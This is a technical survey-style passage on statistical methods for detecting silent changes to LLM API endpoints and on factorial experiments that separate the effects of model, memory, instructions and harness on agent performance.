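1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, together with the logprobs of the likeliest tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20.
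2. Repeat the request N times in each of the two periods.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's logprob within each period.
5. Calculate the statistic S and run a permutation test on it.

S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|

Here, n is the number of different tokens seen, and a₁(i) and a₂(i) are the average logprobs of token i in the two periods. For example, if three tokens move from −0.50 to −0.58, from −1.20 to −1.10, and from −3.00 to −3.12, then S = (0.08 + 0.10 + 0.12)/3 = 0.10.

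Logprobs vary between identical requests because of rounding on the server, so a test for exact equality would constantly raise false alarms. Averaging reduces this variation. Longer prompts helped little, with accuracy differing by about one percentage point between the shortest prompt, at about 1.5 tokens, and the longest, at 33.

The method's main limitation is that it needs logprobs, which many endpoints don't return. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to every endpoint listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, and received logprobs from 164 of the 710 that responded. Some of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, don't return logprobs at all.

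### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that gets similar sensitivity from ordinary text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts on which two or more tokens are nearly tied for most likely.

Low temperature makes these prompts sensitive. If two tokens lead and their scores differ by g, the higher-scoring token's share of the probability is

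p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

Suppose an update moves the logit gap between two single-token answers from 0 to 0.01. At temperature 1, the favored answer's share of responses rises from 50 to 50.25 percent, which would take a huge sample to detect. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73.1 percent, and at 0.001 to 99.995 percent. At the lowest temperature, a few requests are enough to reveal the change, because a model that used to give each answer half the time now nearly always gives the same one.

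The prompt has to start near a tie. If the gap was 1 to begin with, the leading token already has practically all the probability at temperature 0.01, and moving the gap to 1.01 has no visible effect. For two tokens, the paper's general result on how easily a test can detect a small change reduces to

(signal-to-noise ratio)² = p(1 − p) × d² / T²

where d is the change in the gap. At a tie, p(1 − p) stays at one quarter, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls. Away from a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/T² grows, and the ratio goes to zero.

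Exact ties are common in practice, probably because of rounding. They would almost never happen if scores could take any value. Rounding also lets a border input produce both answers at a temperature of exactly zero.

To find border inputs, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs. Each later check collects three new answers per prompt, or 15 in all, and compares how often each token appears:

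total variation distance = ½ × Σ |old share − new share|

The distance is 0 if the token shares match and 1 if the two sets have no token in common. With only three answers, chance alone can produce a large distance. If the reference is split evenly between two tokens, an unchanged endpoint will give the same token all three times a quarter of the time, for a distance of 0.5. Averaging over five prompts makes the result much steadier.

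Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78 percent of 131 endpoints. Finding border inputs doesn't require logprobs or weights, but it requires a temperature at or near zero, which some newer models don't accept. Border inputs are specific to a model, so the tester may have to search again after the model changes.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses another kind of short prompt that requires only text, asking models to pick from a small set of letters, numbers or colors. Models have characteristic favorites, and 250 requests over five such prompts distinguished most pairs among 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The estimated cost of one audit ranged from $0.003 to $0.048 across four models. The test was designed to catch resellers that substitute a cheaper model, so the results are weaker evidence that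 it can detect a small update.

### Why repeated checks need sequential methods

A false-alarm rate of 5 percent may be acceptable for one comparison, but an operator who runs the test every hour makes 8,760 comparisons a year and should expect about 438 false alarms even if the endpoint never changes.

Testing many features at once causes the same problem, as it did with Pope and colleagues' 135 hypotheses. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared texts on features such as sentiment and vocabulary variety, with a separate test for each. One remedy it used is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For a year of hourly checks, the correction would require a p-value below 0.000006. A small change would rarely produce a p-value that low in a single comparison, even if it showed up weakly in every one. The operator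 would also have to decide in advance how many checks to run.

Sequential methods accumulate evidence across checks. One family uses e-values, which work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The tester starts with $1, and each check multiplies the stake by a number that averages at most 1 if the claim is true. In that case, the probability that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how many checks the tester runs.

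One standard way to turn a p-value into such a multiplier is 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.04 gives 2.5, so four in a row turn $1 into $39 and raise an alarm at the $20 threshold. A p-value of 0.5, typical of an unchanged endpoint, gives 0.71 and shrinks the stake. A large change can raise the alarm in one check, but evidence of a small change has to accumulate over several.

A long quiet period can shrink the stake so much that a later change takes a long time to restore it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as online change-point detection, in which the aim is to raise an alarm soon after a change without raising too many false ones. A classical method for this, CUSUM, keeps a running score that can't fall below zero:

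C(new) = max(0, C(old) + x − b)

Here x is the latest measured difference and b is an allowance set slightly above the normal difference. The score stays near zero until a change occurs, then climbs and triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold. A lower threshold detects changes sooner but produces more false alarms.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, used e-value methods in a system called Stability Monitor. It sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each reply into an embedding. The embeddings form a fingerprint of the endpoint, and the system takes a new one every few hours. For each prompt, it compares the new fingerprint with a baseline by energy distance:

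E = 2 × average d(old, new) − average d(old, old) − average d(new, new)

where d is the distance between two embeddings. This closely resembles the MMD, with the signs reversed because d measures difference instead of similarity. If replies are on average 0.4 apart within each batch and 0.5 apart between batches, E is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The system adds up the distances for all prompts, obtains a p-value by permutation and adds it to the accumulated evidence. When the evidence passes a threshold, the system records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

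The researchers tested the system on a model they hosted themselves. In separate trials, they replaced the model with one from another family, upgraded its version, switched the serving software, quantized the weights, and lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The system detected every change at the next fingerprint except the temperature change, which took 18. These trials show that weak evidence can add up to a detection, but they were too few and too short to establish how often the system would raise a false alarm over months.

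Its use of a single baseline is a possible weakness. If the endpoint was behaving unusually when the system took the baseline, every later fingerprint will look different from it. The p-values are then not independent, so the usual guarantee for multiplying e-values may not hold. Leshin and colleagues don't give their exact rule for combining the p-values, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

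### Accuracy and cost on TinyChange

TinyChange, a benchmark introduced with logprob tracking, is used to compare detection methods on small changes. It consists of altered copies of open-weight models, made by training a model further, removing some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The changes range from barely perceptible to severe. The logprob tracking study used 58 copies of each of five models, and the B3IT study used nine models and a wider range of changes.

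Both studies report the AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered model scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. The AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The costs are for a year of hourly monitoring at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, the prices the first study used for GPT-4.1.

| Study | Method | AUC | Cost per year |
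|---|---|---|---|
| First, 5 models | Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| First, 5 models | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| First, 5 models | Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Second, 9 models | B3IT | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Second, 9 models | Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | 0.61 | About $2.20 |
| Second, 9 models | Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, more samples | 0.88 | $67 |

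Logprob tracking is much cheaper, but its lead in accuracy over the algebra questions is less certain because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 for logprob tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for the questions). Its advantage is clearer for the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra questions did so only when one in 16 was removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, a form of training that takes little compute and adds a small number of new weights.

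The yearly costs in the two studies cover different amounts of sampling. At the stated prices, $0.14 pays for one logprob request an hour. The benchmark test used ten samples on each side, which would take 20 hours to collect at that rate. B3IT's $2.20 pays for 15 requests an hour. The cost per request is almost the same, and ten logprob requests an hour would cost about $1.40 a year. An individual developer could afford either method. DailyBench ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

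The AUC averages over all alarm thresholds, including ones that would raise false alarms every day, so an AUC of 0.9 doesn't mean that an hourly monitor will catch 90 percent of changes. A practical monitor needs a strict threshold and will miss more of the small changes. Model Equality Testing's low AUC is consistent with its 77.4 percent power in the original paper, because the quantization and watermarking tested there are larger changes than many in TinyChange.

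Stability Monitor has no published TinyChange result. It makes 800 requests per fingerprint, while B3IT makes 15 per check, but it uses the same prompts for every endpoint and continues to use them after a change.

### Monitoring live endpoints

Nobody outside a provider knows for certain when a live endpoint has changed, so the number of changes a study detects depends heavily on its rule for reporting them. The two largest monitoring studies used different rules.

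| | Logprob tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | 189, from 10 providers | 53 |
| Schedule | Hourly, for more than four months in 2025 | Daily, for 23 days |
| Rule for reporting a change | S above 1.0, and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average | Average distance below 0.5 for at least four days, then above 0.5 for as long |
| Result | 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints | Changes at 8 endpoints |
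| Outside confirmation | None | One change listed in a provider's changelog |

For logprob tracking, Chauvin and colleagues compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the next 24. Each set covered a full day, which should cancel out regular differences between busy and quiet hours. The threshold of 1.0 is high, because an average logprob shift of 1 multiplies or divides a token's probability by about 2.7. The method detected much smaller shifts in the benchmark, so many small changes probably went unreported. Comparing neighboring days would also miss a gradual drift over several weeks, which a fixed baseline might catch.

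The study observed the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, some for longer than others, so the 37 suspected changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of them appeared on both the free and paid endpoints for the same model, so the number of separate events may be slightly lower. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per endpoint per year, followed by Lambda at 1.9. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so public weights did not guarantee a stable service.

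None of the suspected changes occurred at OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, which the study observed for a combined 6.9 years. The average rate would have produced about six, so chance is an unlikely explanation. These endpoints could still have changed at a rate of up to roughly 0.4 times per endpoint per year, and there could have been any number of changes too small to meet the rule.

OpenAI's servers were probably changing. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 readings of OpenAI's system_fingerprint field for six model names from March to May 2026. Even the steadiest dated snapshot returned 37 different values, and no value accounted for more than 18.8 percent of any model's readings. They concluded that this much variation would defeat methods that treat a model's outputs as a direct sign of its identity. The 2025 study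 raised no alarms, which suggests that tests on averaged logprobs can tolerate such variation, at least with a high threshold. But the two studies cover different periods, so they can't show how changes in the field relate to changes in the logprobs.

B3IT's 8 changes at 53 endpoints over 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This doesn't show that changes became more frequent after 2025, because the team had chosen mostly cheap endpoints at which it could find border inputs and used a different rule for counting changes. The rule was also strict. If an endpoint that used to split evenly between two tokens settled on one of them, the distance would be only 0.5, so passing the threshold generally required a shift on nearly all the prompts or some new answers.

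Stability Monitor also followed one open-weight model, Kimi K2, at several providers. In November 2025, it detected no changes at the endpoint of Moonshot, the company that made the model, but it detected one at nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint. It is more likely that DeepInfra was sending requests to servers with different setups, so that each fingerprint captured a different mix, than that it was updating the model every few hours. If so, a measure of the endpoint's constant variability would be more useful than a count of changes. Leshin and colleagues also compared the providers with one another over two days that month. Each provider's fingerprints were closest to its own other fingerprints, so the providers could be told apart even though they served the same named model.

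### Which detections had outside confirmation

Information from the hosting companies directly confirmed two detections. One of the eight changes that B3IT detected matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On January 29, 2026, Together began sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. Stability Monitor detected the other confirmed change in December 2025 at Parasail, another host of Kimi K2. Parasail's team said that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

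The evidence is weaker for two more B3IT detections, which involved a DeepSeek model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together's changelog records a replacement of the same model on January 23. Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have made the same switch at about that time, but Together's changelog can't confirm it.

Chauvin and colleagues suspected 37 changes from logprobs and asked some of the providers about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. This makes the changes detected at Nebius more believable in general but does not confirm any particular one.

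Providers' usual practices help explain why detected changes are so rarely confirmed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through APIs. Eight kept a public changelog, but fewer than half documented changes in the behavior of existing versions. Among seven hosting companies, only Together disclosed the numerical precision of the models it served. Six of the nine model companies had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it, which adds a legal risk for outside monitors.

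A missing changelog entry is therefore weak evidence that an alarm was false. But the confirmed cases don't show that these methods are as sensitive on commercial endpoints as they are in the laboratory. Replacing a model with one twice its size is a large change, and no monitor has yet been confirmed to detect a change as small as one training step on a commercial endpoint.

### What an alarm means for an agent

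A detected change may not affect any task that the user cares about. Gao and colleagues compared the distances between versions of Llama with the differences in their scores on a programming test. Distance accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in those differences. Some pairs were far apart but had similar scores, often because the two versions failed in different ways. A sensitive monitor is therefore best used to trigger further testing. After an alarm on a coding agent's endpoint, the operator could run checks that would be too expensive to run every hour, such as repeating a set of coding tasks and counting the files the agent reads.

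The alarm also doesn't identify the cause of a change. Together's model replacement and Parasail's hardware move both showed up only as a shift in the outputs. Miao and colleagues found that changing the requested settings or hidden instructions could make their test reject an endpoint even when the model was the same. If the tester has recorded the most common answers of several candidate models, their method can estimate which one best matches the new behavior. This helps when a whole model has been replaced, but it can't distinguish a new safety filter from a small training update.

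Some changes at the provider may escape these tests altogether:

- **Changes that affect only some requests.** If a fraction π of requests goes to an altered version, the average logprob moves by only π times the full amount. A gradual rollout or a routing fault, such as one of those Anthropic had in 2025, can therefore stay below the threshold.
- **Changes that appear later in a reply.** Logprob tracking and B3IT normally examine only the first token. A setting that makes long answers end sooner might leave it untouched.
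- **Changes outside the test's subject.** Text prompts would probably have missed the fault in image understanding that OpenAI fixed in September 2026. Tests on text also don't examine an agent's choice of tools. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to those choices, by comparing how often the model picks each tool in a set of fixed situations.
- **Changes that the provider hides.** A provider could recognize a repeated "x" and return stored results. There is no sign that any did so in these studies, but a fixed public prompt makes it easier.

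Providers can also unintentionally make monitoring more expensive. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

None of these tests can detect a change on the user's side, because the monitor sends its own short prompts straight to the endpoint, without the agent's harness, memory or user corrections. A steady result therefore helps narrow down why the agent's behavior changed. If the coding agent began reading fewer files on Wednesday while the endpoint's logprobs stayed level until Thursday's update, the update can't have caused Wednesday's drop, and a silent change to the model becomes less likely. The memory clean-up and Monday's correction would then be worth investigating. If both the file reads and the logprobs changed on Thursday, the update would be a more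 likely cause, but the operator would still need to run the agent on the old and new models with the same memory to measure how much of the drop it caused.

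## Experiments that vary the model, the instructions and the memory separately

An operator who has kept copies of an agent's old and new memory, and can still call both models, can measure the effect of each by running the same tasks under every combination of old and new. Statisticians call this a factorial experiment. Suppose an agent's success rate rose from 40 to 80 percent over a period in which both its model and its memory changed. Rerunning the tasks under all four combinations might give these invented results, in percent:

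| | Old memory | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 55 |
| New model | 50 | 80 |

### Dividing the gain

Replacing the old model raises the success rate from 40 to 50 percent, and then replacing the old memory raises it to 80 percent. If the operator replaces the memory first, the rate rises to 55 percent, and the new model then raises it to 80 percent. The model's share of the 40-point gain is therefore 10 or 25 points, depending on which part the operator replaces first.

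The shares differ because of an interaction. If the two effects simply added up, the new setup would score 40 + 10 + 15 = 65 percent. It scores 80, and the extra 15 points appear only when the new model has the new memory:

interaction = 80 − 50 − 55 + 40 = 15

A common convention is to average over the orders. This assigns (10 + 25)/2 = 17.5 points to the model and (15 + 30)/2 = 22.5 to the memory, which add up to 40. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values. With two causes, the method splits the 15-point interaction equally, but nothing in the data shows that half of it belongs to the model.

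Many decisions don't require shares. For a decision about whether to undo one of the changes, the relevant figure is the loss that would result. Undoing the model update but keeping the new memory would lower success by 25 points, and undoing the memory change but keeping the new model would lower it by 30. These losses add up to more than 40 because undoing either change also removes the interaction. Someone reconstructing what happened can use the actual order of events. If the memory changed on Wednesday and the model on Thursday, success rose by 15 points and then by 25. The averages are mainly useful for a report that needs one set of shares adding up to the total.

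### Running the comparison

Interactions take many runs to measure. With 100 runs of each combination, the margin of error is about 9 points for the average effect of changing the model and about 19 points for the interaction, so an interaction of 15 points could be due to chance. Reducing the interaction's margin to 5 points would take about 1,400 runs of each combination. These figures assume that all runs are independent. Using the same tasks in every combination and comparing results task by task usually narrows these margins.

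*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduced TRACE, software that lets a researcher change an agent's model, system prompt, tools or memory while keeping everything else the same. It can run the combinations in random order, so that a silent update halfway through doesn't affect only one of them. In Hagar's experiment, the agent could not edit its memory, which kept one run from altering the next. The experiment also included a placebo, a memory stating that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, to check whether the mere presence of a memory could explain some of the other results. Averaged over the models, the placebo had no detectable effect.

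The coding agent may have begun reading fewer files because of a correction, a memory clean-up or an update. Each change can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and the three changes can be introduced in six orders. Testing the old setup and then each change alone takes only four combinations, but it can't show whether the changes interact.

Another shortcut is to run a carefully chosen half of the combinations. *MemTrial* (2026), a study of agents that manage investment portfolios, tests four retrieved memories this way, with 8 combinations instead of 16. The experiment then can't separate each memory's effect from the joint effect of the other three, which may be acceptable if those joint effects are small. With only three causes, the shortcut is riskier because it mixes the update's effect with the interaction between the correction and the clean-up.

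### A memory's effect can depend on the model

Hagar asked six models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections and gave every model the same ten search results for each question. One result per question was a misleading article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory. In one condition, the agent's memory recorded that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. The table shows the percentage of answers that cited the misleading article.

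| Model | No memory | Distrust memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 | 20 |
| Three OpenAI models | 0 | 0 |

An operator who tested a switch from Sonnet to Opus with an empty memory would have seen the rate fall only from 26 to 24 percent. For a user with the distrust memory, the same switch would have raised it from 20 to 54 percent. The interaction is 36 points, though with 50 answers in each cell its margin of error is about 25 points, and choosing this pair of models after seeing the results probably exaggerates it. The increase for Opus alone was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Most API monitors run canary tasks without any memory, so they can't detect this kind of change.

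A model can also affect memory by writing it. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested two small open-weight models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, on 48 scripted histories. Each model wrote notes on every history, and both models then answered questions from both sets of notes. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

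| | Notes written by Llama | Notes written by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama answers | 37.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen answers | 33.9 | 47.2 |

An operator who moved from Llama to Qwen and had Qwen rewrite the notes would see accuracy rise by 9.6 points. Averaged over the order of the two changes, the better notes raised accuracy by 11.6 points and using Qwen to answer lowered it by 2.0. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that Qwen was better at answering the questions. The interaction between the two changes was 3.4 points, with a margin of error of roughly 3.7 if the four results are treated as independent, so it may not be real.

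Qwen's notes were better because they left out less. In a preliminary check, they retained 85.6 percent of the evidence needed to answer the questions, compared with 64.5 percent for Llama's. Qwen also answered more questions correctly when given the full transcript, about 91 percent compared with 71 percent for Llama.

Goyal and Ray had planned to test whether inheriting another model's notes reduces performance, averaged over both directions. It didn't, because Llama's 9.9-point gain from Qwen's notes nearly canceled out Qwen's 13.3-point loss from Llama's. An operator upgrading from one model to the other would care only about the result for that direction.

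The researchers also tested a fixed-format database, in which the models filled in values but did not choose how to record them. Changing the model that wrote the database altered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point on average. However, the researchers had designed the format around the test's own facts, and an agent's real history would rarely fit a format so well.

### Models and harnesses

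The same design can separate the effect of a model from that of its harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 100 software tasks, with two runs of each combination. The success rate moved by 8.5 to 13.0 points when only the harness changed, and by 2.5 to 5.0 points when only the model changed.

This doesn't show that harnesses matter more in general, because a factorial experiment measures only the effects of the particular replacements tested. The researchers chose models that were close together on a leaderboard, while their harnesses ranged from a deliberately bare design to one with self-checking and error recovery. Less similar models or more similar harnesses could have reversed the result.

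Zhang and colleagues also found that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Some of these reversals could be noise. For example, GLM-5.1 beat Kimi K2.6 in the bare harness by 52.5 to 52.0 percent, a difference of one success in 200. Moving from the barest to the fullest harness added 13.0 points for GLM-5.1 but 8.5 for each of the other models, which is a stronger sign that model and harness interact. Two runs are few for measuring that difference too.

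Studies also differ in how they assign credit for interactions. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares agents on medical tasks, defines the "harness share" of the variation in scores to include the whole interaction between model and harness. In the 40-point example, assigning the whole interaction to memory would credit memory with 30 points and the model with 10. A reader who sees only the shares can't tell how much of the difference between them comes from this choice, so a study should publish the score of every combination.

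### Does an old instruction leave a residue?

Tallam's *Layered Mutability* experiments varied an agent's instructions and memory. Tallam's framework has five layers: pretraining, the later training that shapes a model's conduct, the agent's written description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its weights during use. Tallam argues that restoring a visible layer may not undo effects that have already reached a deeper one. For example, an operator might restore an agent's old self-description and still see the behavior that the edited version encouraged.

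In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 mini received either a baseline description, with instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty, or an edited one, with instructions to be concise and decisive. Before some tests, the agent built up a memory from five messages in which a user asked for fast, confident advice. A second model, GPT-4.1, rated how strongly the agent's answers to five workplace problems showed the decisive style, on a scale from 1 to 7.

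| | No memory | Memory built up earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline description | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Edited description | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The agent built its memory while using the edited description. When Tallam restored the baseline description but kept the memory, the score fell only from 7.0 to 5.4. The residue, as a share of the original shift, was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The figure depends on the chosen score. The same calculation gives 0.65 for the answers' bias toward action and 0.94 for their loss of thoroughness. Memory adds 3.4 points under the baseline description and none under the edited one, where the score was already 7, the top of the scale. The apparent strong negative interaction may therefore reflect the limit of the scale.

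The experiment shows that the stored memories affected the answers, but not that the edited description had a lasting effect. The user had asked for speed over completeness in the messages, and an agent that remembers such requests can be expected to follow them. A fairer test would send the same five messages to an agent that had used the baseline description all along. If that agent also scored 5.4, the earlier edit would have had no effect on the score.

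### The two-model pilot

A later pilot used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and three runs of each. It replaced the judge's scores with two measures of distance from the control answer: the share of characters that would have to change to match it, and the distance between embeddings. The table shows the average embedding distances and answer lengths.

| Condition | GPT-4o mini: distance | Length (characters) | Claude Haiku 4.5: distance | Length (characters) |
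|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: baseline description, no memory | 0 | 1,580 | 0 | 1,726 |
| Edited description | 0.153 | 508 | 0.130 | 1,530 |
| Edited description and memory | 0.196 | 318 | 0.184 | 818 |
| Baseline restored, memory kept | 0.149 | 575 | 0.145 | 1,143 |

For each task and run, Tallam divided the distance after restoring the baseline by the distance with both the edit and the memory. The ratio averaged 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which looks like a large residue in both models.

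The control distances are zero because Tallam compared each control answer with itself, so the pilot did not measure a noise floor. Two separate answers to the same open-ended question can differ considerably, and this variation contributes to every other distance in the table. If rerunning the control had given an average distance of 0.10, subtracting it from both of GPT-4o mini's distances would reduce the ratio of the averages from 0.76 to 0.51. With a noise floor of 0.14, the ratio would be 0.16. Subtraction is only a rough correction, but these examples show that the ratio could change substantially if the noise floor were measured.

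The pilot also had no condition that restored the baseline description and cleared the memory. As Tallam notes, such a condition would send the model exactly the same input as the control, since the model keeps nothing between requests. Comparing the answers from the two conditions would therefore provide the missing noise floor.

Interpreting the ratio as a residue of the edit has a more basic problem. In the pilot, the memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers written in advance, so the edited description had no influence on it. After Tallam restored the baseline description, the model received it along with these 50 items, exactly as it would have if nobody had ever edited the description. The pilot can show that adding the items changes the answers, but not that an earlier edit does.

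Differences in answer length also complicate the comparison. GPT-4o mini's control answers averaged 1,580 characters, and its answers after the baseline was restored averaged 575. Turning an answer of one length into an answer of the other means adding or deleting at least about 1,000 characters, or 64 percent of the longer text, regardless of content. The measured character distance was 76 percent. Tallam gives more weight to the embedding distances because their formula ignores vector length. Those distances can still depend on text length, though, since a short answer usually leaves out points that a long one covers.

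*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) controls for input length by padding every prompt, including those without a memory, to the same total length with unrelated text. Tallam has planned a larger study with a similar condition and another that restores the description and clears the memory. The study would collect 2,700 answers from three models and include a separate analysis of answers of matched length. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

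The plan's main statistic for residue divides the distance after restoring the baseline with memory by the distance after restoring it without memory. If repeated answers are nearly identical, the second distance is close to zero, and the ratio could be very large even when the memory has little effect. The difference between the two distances would be easier to interpret.

### AgingBench: decline without an update

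An agent can also get worse while its model stays the same, simply because its memory keeps growing. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built AgingBench to measure this. It generates long series of conversations containing planted facts and asks the agent about them at intervals. The main experiments have 50 sessions, with about 122,000 tokens of conversation. Software scores each answer against a known correct one, without a judge model. The benchmark distinguishes four kinds of decline:

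| Kind | What goes wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Summarizing or rewriting drops a fact | Share of facts missing from memory at the end |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy on facts still in memory |
| Revision | The agent gives an outdated value | Share of changed facts answered with another version |
| Maintenance | An event such as a model replacement removes facts | Extra loss compared with a run without the event |

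Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems and six models in six settings, such as research, software planning and personal scheduling. No memory system did best on all four measures. The next table gives the percentage of fact questions that each of two models answered correctly after 50 sessions.

| Memory system | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 8 | 94 |
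| Search over the stored history | 58 | 62 |
| Notes managed by the model | 19 | 87 |
| Notes repeatedly consolidated by the model | 7 | 2 |

Moving to GPT-6 Luna improved accuracy by 86 points when the model could see the whole history, but by only 4 when it had to search for the relevant passages. The search system often missed the right passage among many similar ones, so the model never received it. With consolidated notes, both models had lost most of the facts. Any claim about how a model upgrade affects recall therefore needs to name the memory system.

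GPT-4o mini rarely declined to answer when the search failed. It increasingly gave a similar fact about someone else instead, so its replies looked normal. The prompt specified a bare name or number, which may have made the model less likely to decline.

At session 30, the maintenance test replaced the model that wrote the memory but kept the old model for answering questions. A paired run without the replacement showed how many facts the agent would have lost anyway. When GPT-4o mini took over notes that GPT-6 Luna had been managing, the agent lost an extra 18 percent of its stored facts. The reverse replacement saved 21 percent. Upgrading the model that managed consolidated notes from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 caused an extra loss of 64 percent. Systems that kept the raw history or stored separate items were almost unaffected.

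Results varied widely between histories. The average loss was 18 percent, with a standard deviation of 25 points over 18 histories, so the average is fairly reliable but a poor guide to what would happen to one particular agent. In a real upgrade, the new model would usually answer the questions too, and its effect as a reader could offset or add to its effect as a writer.

*RPMem* (2026) also replaced a model halfway through a series of sessions, but kept the old model's trained gate, which controls how new sessions update the memory. Compared with a run that used the new model's own gate from the start, final accuracy was 6 points lower when the models were swapped in one direction and 10 points lower in the other.

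### Failures to write, retrieve and use a memory

When an agent gives a wrong answer, the fact may never have reached its memory, its search may have missed it, or the model may have seen it and still answered wrongly. AgingBench separates these failures by repeating each question under three conditions:

- P1: The agent works as usual.
- P2: Software gives the agent the relevant items from its own memory, so the search can't fail.
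- P3: Software gives the agent the relevant passages from the original conversations, so neither the writing nor the search can fail.

Differences in accuracy then give the size of each kind of error:

retrieval error = P2 − P1

writing error = P3 − P2

use error = 1 − P3

For example, if accuracy is 60 percent in P1, 85 in P2 and 98 in P3, retrieval accounts for 25 points of error, writing for 13 and use for 2. P2 and P3 also include competing facts, such as old values, so the model still has to pick out the correct fact.

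Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a full factorial experiment. It omits the combination of a perfectly written memory with the agent's own search. If the agent never stored a fact and its search would have missed it anyway, the method counts a writing error, because P2 fails and P3 succeeds. Yet improving the notes alone would not fix the answer. Testing the missing combination would reveal such cases.

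Goyal and Ray used a similar sequence of tests. With model-written notes, about 80 percent of the lost accuracy came from writing the notes and 6 percent from retrieving them. Retrieval accounted for 81 percent of the loss when the system searched pieces of the transcript instead. These results suggest checking what the memory contains and what the search returned before attributing a memory failure to a new model.

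AgingBench's scores are probably higher than agents would achieve in real use, because its main questions name the fact the agent must find. When AgingBench instead gave the agent a task that depended on the fact, such as drafting an email to the user's current nutritionist, accuracy was lower in every memory system tested. Most of the failed replies still looked complete.

### Memories that make agents worse

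Memory can raise an agent's average score while causing it to fail tasks it used to solve. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, call this memory-induced degradation. They gave agents lessons drawn from earlier runs and measured gain and regression separately. Gain is how often the agent succeeds with memory on tasks it usually failed without it, and regression is how often it fails with memory on tasks it usually solved without it.

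Rerunning the agent without memory produced a regression rate of 9.7 percent, so a similar rate with memory is not evidence that memory does harm. Existing memory methods had similar or higher rates. WikiTrace, a system introduced in the same study, links each lesson to a record of the run it came from, so the agent can check the lesson. Its regression rate was 4.5 percent, compared with 6.5 percent for the same lessons without the links. Both rates are below the rerun rate, probably because useful lessons also prevent some random failures.

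The researchers then examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judge model compared each failed run with a successful one and attributed 184 of the failures, or 52 percent, to a memory the agent had followed. In 70 of these cases the memory was wrong, and in 41 it did not apply to the task. In 45 the agent misused a valid memory, and in 28 it overlooked a better one.

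These counts are suggestive, but chance could account for some of the failures. An agent that solves a task 90 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of passing three runs in a row, and will still fail one in ten later runs. Coding agents' runs also tend to diverge early even when nothing has changed, so finding where two runs diverge doesn't establish the cause. A more direct test would delete the suspected memory, keep the rest and repeat the task several times. The same method can test stored user corrections.

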